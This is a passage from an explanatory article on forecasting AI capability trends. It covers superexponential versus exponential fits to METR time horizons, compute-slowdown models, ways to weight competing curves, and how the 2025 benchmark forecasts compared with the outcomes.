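The two trends are hard to tell apart at first. After 29 months, the horizon has grown 32-fold if doubling times shrink and 17-fold if they stay constant. That gap is within METR's usual measurement error.

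If a quadratic fitted to the logarithm of the horizon starts at the same pace and speeds up at the same initial rate as Kokotajlo's trend, it produces about 14 doublings in 70 months, and the horizon never becomes infinite. A forecaster who finds the infinite-horizon argument convincing should therefore use a curve whose horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, rather than a quadratic.

The 70-month limit depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate of shrinking, not on the present time horizon. A trend that starts at one minute becomes infinite on the same day as one that starts at one week. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 140 months, and at 20% it would be 35. With a first doubling of 4.3 months, the estimate from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 10% rate gives 43 months.

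The AI Futures Project's full model has a similar parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling gets. In January 2026, METR said that changing this parameter alone could put the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but says there is little data on how strong this effect will be.

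METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves this parameter out. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and assumes that AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is still late 2032, so fast progress doesn't require shrinking doublings. But the author gives the exact date little weight and doubts that anyone can test the model on older data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

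### The case for a straight trend or a slowdown

The simplest argument for a straight trend is that METR's original time-horizon trend stayed smooth from 2019 to 2025, even as developers changed how they improved their models. A forecaster who expects the next few years to be different needs a specific reason.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that the inputs to progress may stop growing so fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would do to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Computing power and the time horizon had both grown at steady exponential rates, and under these assumptions the two growth rates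 are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, and found that a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period.

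Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same algorithms. On log scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, and one shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. They don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

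They acknowledge that their model has no term for research labor, so in it AI can't speed up progress by doing the researchers' work. The AI Futures Project gives labor a large role, particularly the skill of choosing good experiments. Much of the disagreement about the curve is therefore about whether computing power or skilled labor limits AI research.

Progress may also slow because some gains happen only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year and attributed much of this growth to reinforcement learning. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but not once it was a large part. The post expected growth to return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It also noted that growth in horizons sped up in 2024 and 2025 while growth in computing costs did not, which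 is a problem for the compute model.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the best ECI score was above the line through earlier reasoning models. A slowdown is still possible in 2027, but the forecaster can no longer treat the faster pace as a brief exception.

### Hilton's 5% and the reply

*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argues that a forecaster should give a superexponential fit to METR's time horizons no more than about 5% of the weight. Hilton expects faster-than-exponential growth eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, and accepts that near-term growth could be faster than recent growth. But Hilton objects to measuring how quickly the trend has steepened and assuming that it will keep steepening at that rate.

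Hilton's main reason for expecting an exponential is that reinforcement learning explains the recent steepening and should have a temporary effect. Another technique may bring another jump, but we can't predict when from the shape of this one. There is also a theoretical reason. A system learning tasks that are twice as long gets feedback half as often, so its training should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the time horizon should too.

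Hilton recommends replacing the superexponential fit with an exponential that has wide error bars on its slope, and giving recent data more weight for nearer targets. A one-year forecast would use the last year of data, and a five-year forecast would use the last five years.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the two sides mostly agreed about the data, which hardly distinguish between the curves. The group's original forecast had weighted exponential and superexponential growth equally for conceptual reasons. The group's members found it very hard to believe that going from million-year to ten-million-year tasks would take as much extra effective computing power as going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks. Hilton answered that a system with 99% reliability on million-year tasks would still be less reliable on ten of them in a row. If the ten were independent, its chance of completing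 them all would be about 90%.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Hilton's 5% reflects how much the measurements support the curve, while the group's equal weighting comes from an argument that doesn't depend on the measurements. Similarly, a low MSE is a poor reason to give a quadratic fit a weight of 40%, and a forecaster who gives it that weight should be able to explain what will keep progress accelerating.

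Progress in mathematics has since made Hilton less certain. The AI researcher Noam Brown described four levels of mathematics problems that take a good mathematician about five seconds, one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes. AI systems mastered them roughly a year apart. If the length of problems AI can solve grew tenfold each year, AI would not solve one that takes thousands of hours until about 2028, but it solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026.

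That looks faster than exponential, but developers announce the problems their systems solve, not every problem they try. Epoch AI's index of mathematics scores also didn't accelerate over the same period, and Hilton wants a more careful study before drawing a conclusion.

### Weighting the two dates

The simplest way to report this uncertainty is to publish both dates. In the invented series, the quadratic reaches a score of 90 in March 2027 and the line reaches it in April 2029. Readers can then see how much the date depends on the choice of curve, but not which date the forecaster considers more likely.

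Stated probabilities add that information. Suppose the forecaster expects some recent gains to run out and gives the line 60% and the quadratic 40%. The weighted average of the two dates is

0.6 × 3.25 + 0.4 × 1.16 = 2.41 years after the last record

or the end of May 2028. Neither curve supports this date. By then the line is at 77, still 13 points short of the target, while the quadratic passed 90 fifteen months earlier and is at 166.

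The average also doesn't show how the probability is distributed. Suppose the error in each date is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of eight months for the line and four for the quadratic.

| Year a system first scores 90 | If the line is right | If the quadratic is right | With 60/40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 32% | 13% |
| 2027 | 3% | 68% | 29% |
| 2028 | 32% | 1% | 20% |
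| 2029 | 52% | 0% | 31% |
| 2030 or later | 13% | 0% | 8% |

The probability peaks in 2027 and again in 2029, with a dip in 2028, the year that contains the average date. The probability is only 8% for the six months around the average date, compared with 22% for the six months around the quadratic's date and 18% for the six months around the line's.

The median has a similar weakness. It falls in August 2028 but moves to June 2027 if the forecaster swaps the weights. Averaging the predicted scores instead of the dates gives a date of mid-October 2027, seven months earlier than the average date, with the same curves and weights.

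The forecast is clearer when reported as the probability of reaching the target by certain dates, here 42% by the end of 2027 and 61% by the end of 2028. This also works if one curve never reaches the target and so gives no date to average. The errors in the example are much smaller than five records can justify. With realistic errors, the two clusters would overlap and the forecast would include some probability of never reaching the target.

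Averaging does less harm when the curves nearly agree. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives the example of somebody who believes in acceleration and puts equal weight on the quadratic and the power law. The two curves reach a 125-year horizon at 50% success in December 2029 and June 2030, so a date halfway between them is a fair summary of both.

Weights also let the forecaster say in advance how a new result would change the forecast. For January 1, 2027, the line predicts a record of 54 and the quadratic predicts 82. Assuming one of the two curves is right, their prediction intervals imply that a record of 60 on that day would raise the line's weight from 60% to about 91%, while a record of 80 would raise the quadratic's from 40% to about 92%. A record of 68 would leave both weights almost unchanged.

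### Flatter trends, shorter forecasts and other measures

A forecaster who expects gains to shrink can use a damped trend, as Gardner and McKenzie did. In the invented series, the record rose by 25 points in the last year, or 12.5 per half-year. If that pace continued from the latest record, a system would score 90 in November 2027. If each half-year's gain were 10% smaller than the one before, the date would be July 2028. If each gain were 20% smaller, the date would be April 2032, and the score would never rise above 93.

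The damping rate therefore matters as much as the curvature of a quadratic, and five records can't determine it either.

Another option is to forecast only as far ahead as the series reaches back. The five invented records cover two years, so the forecast would stop in January 2028. The forecaster could report a 42% chance that a system will score 90 by then and give no date for the remaining 58%. This is only a rule of thumb, but it prevents a short series from producing a date decades away.

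METR's series goes back to 2019, which would allow a forecast to about 2033, but the faster pace began only around 2024. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expresses little confidence in extrapolating even four years ahead. Growth in computing power might slow by then, and automated research might speed up progress.

Using a different measure sometimes makes the choice of curve less important. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supplemented the time horizon with the leading AI company's revenue and with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It added these measures partly because people disagreed so strongly about the shape of the time-horizon trend.

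Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift is 2, that the uplift of an Automated Coder would be 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 18 months. Curvature has little effect here because the target is only a few doublings away.

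Uplift is hard to measure, however. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, while METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but considered that too low. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for an Automated Coder from all three measures, which made him somewhat more confident. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

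### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with what happened. Most respondents had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
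|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, was 13 points too low.

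On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some forecasters expected the score to quickly reach the benchmark's ceiling of around 90%. Epoch AI found no clear reason why it didn't. Faulty questions probably make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark, and the models in Epoch AI's own tests had together solved 87% of the problems.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by the written explanations, Epoch AI thinks some forecasters relied on a general impression that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks.

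Pimpale and colleagues' fitted S-curves missed in the same directions as the survey, by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench. The similar errors suggest that neither human judgment nor an S-curve could predict how progress would differ between benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the survey was much more accurate than the curve.

The explanations also contain two avoidable mistakes. Some RE-Bench forecasts were above 1.82, roughly the highest score Epoch AI thinks is possible. Some forecasters started from an outdated SWE-bench Verified record of 55%, when o3 had already reached 71.7%.

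The survey's question about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used an outdated starting figure. It gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

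One year and five benchmarks are a small sample, and longer forecasts have been less stable. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a January 2026 forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend to allow for a faster recent pace. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the author expected the year-end figure to be more than 100 hours.

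The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because of changes to the model. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the group assessed that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

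### What to publish with the forecast

Because forecasts change so much, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends using them to prepare for several possible futures and naming the events that should prompt a reassessment. One example is an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. For a benchmark forecast, the event can be a particular score on a certain date.

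A forecast should state which version of the data it uses, even when the benchmark's name hasn't changed. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one correction to its calculations cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. Such a correction lowers both the latest record and the slope of the fitted curve.

The table is a checklist for publishing a forecast, filled in for the invented series with the line as the main curve.

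| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Five record scores from January 2024 to January 2026, dated by model release, with a saved copy |
| Version | Version of the index, test conditions, and the date of the copy |
| Scale | Original points, with no upper limit |
| Curve and target date | Straight line, 60% weight because some recent gains may run out; reaches 90 in April 2029 |
| Held-out error | RMSE of 9.1 points half a year ahead, from two tests (quadratic: 7.1) |
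| Date without the last record | May 2031 |
| Date under the rival curve | March 2027, from a quadratic with 40% weight |
| What would change the forecast | A record of 80 or more on January 1, 2027 would shift most of the weight to the quadratic |
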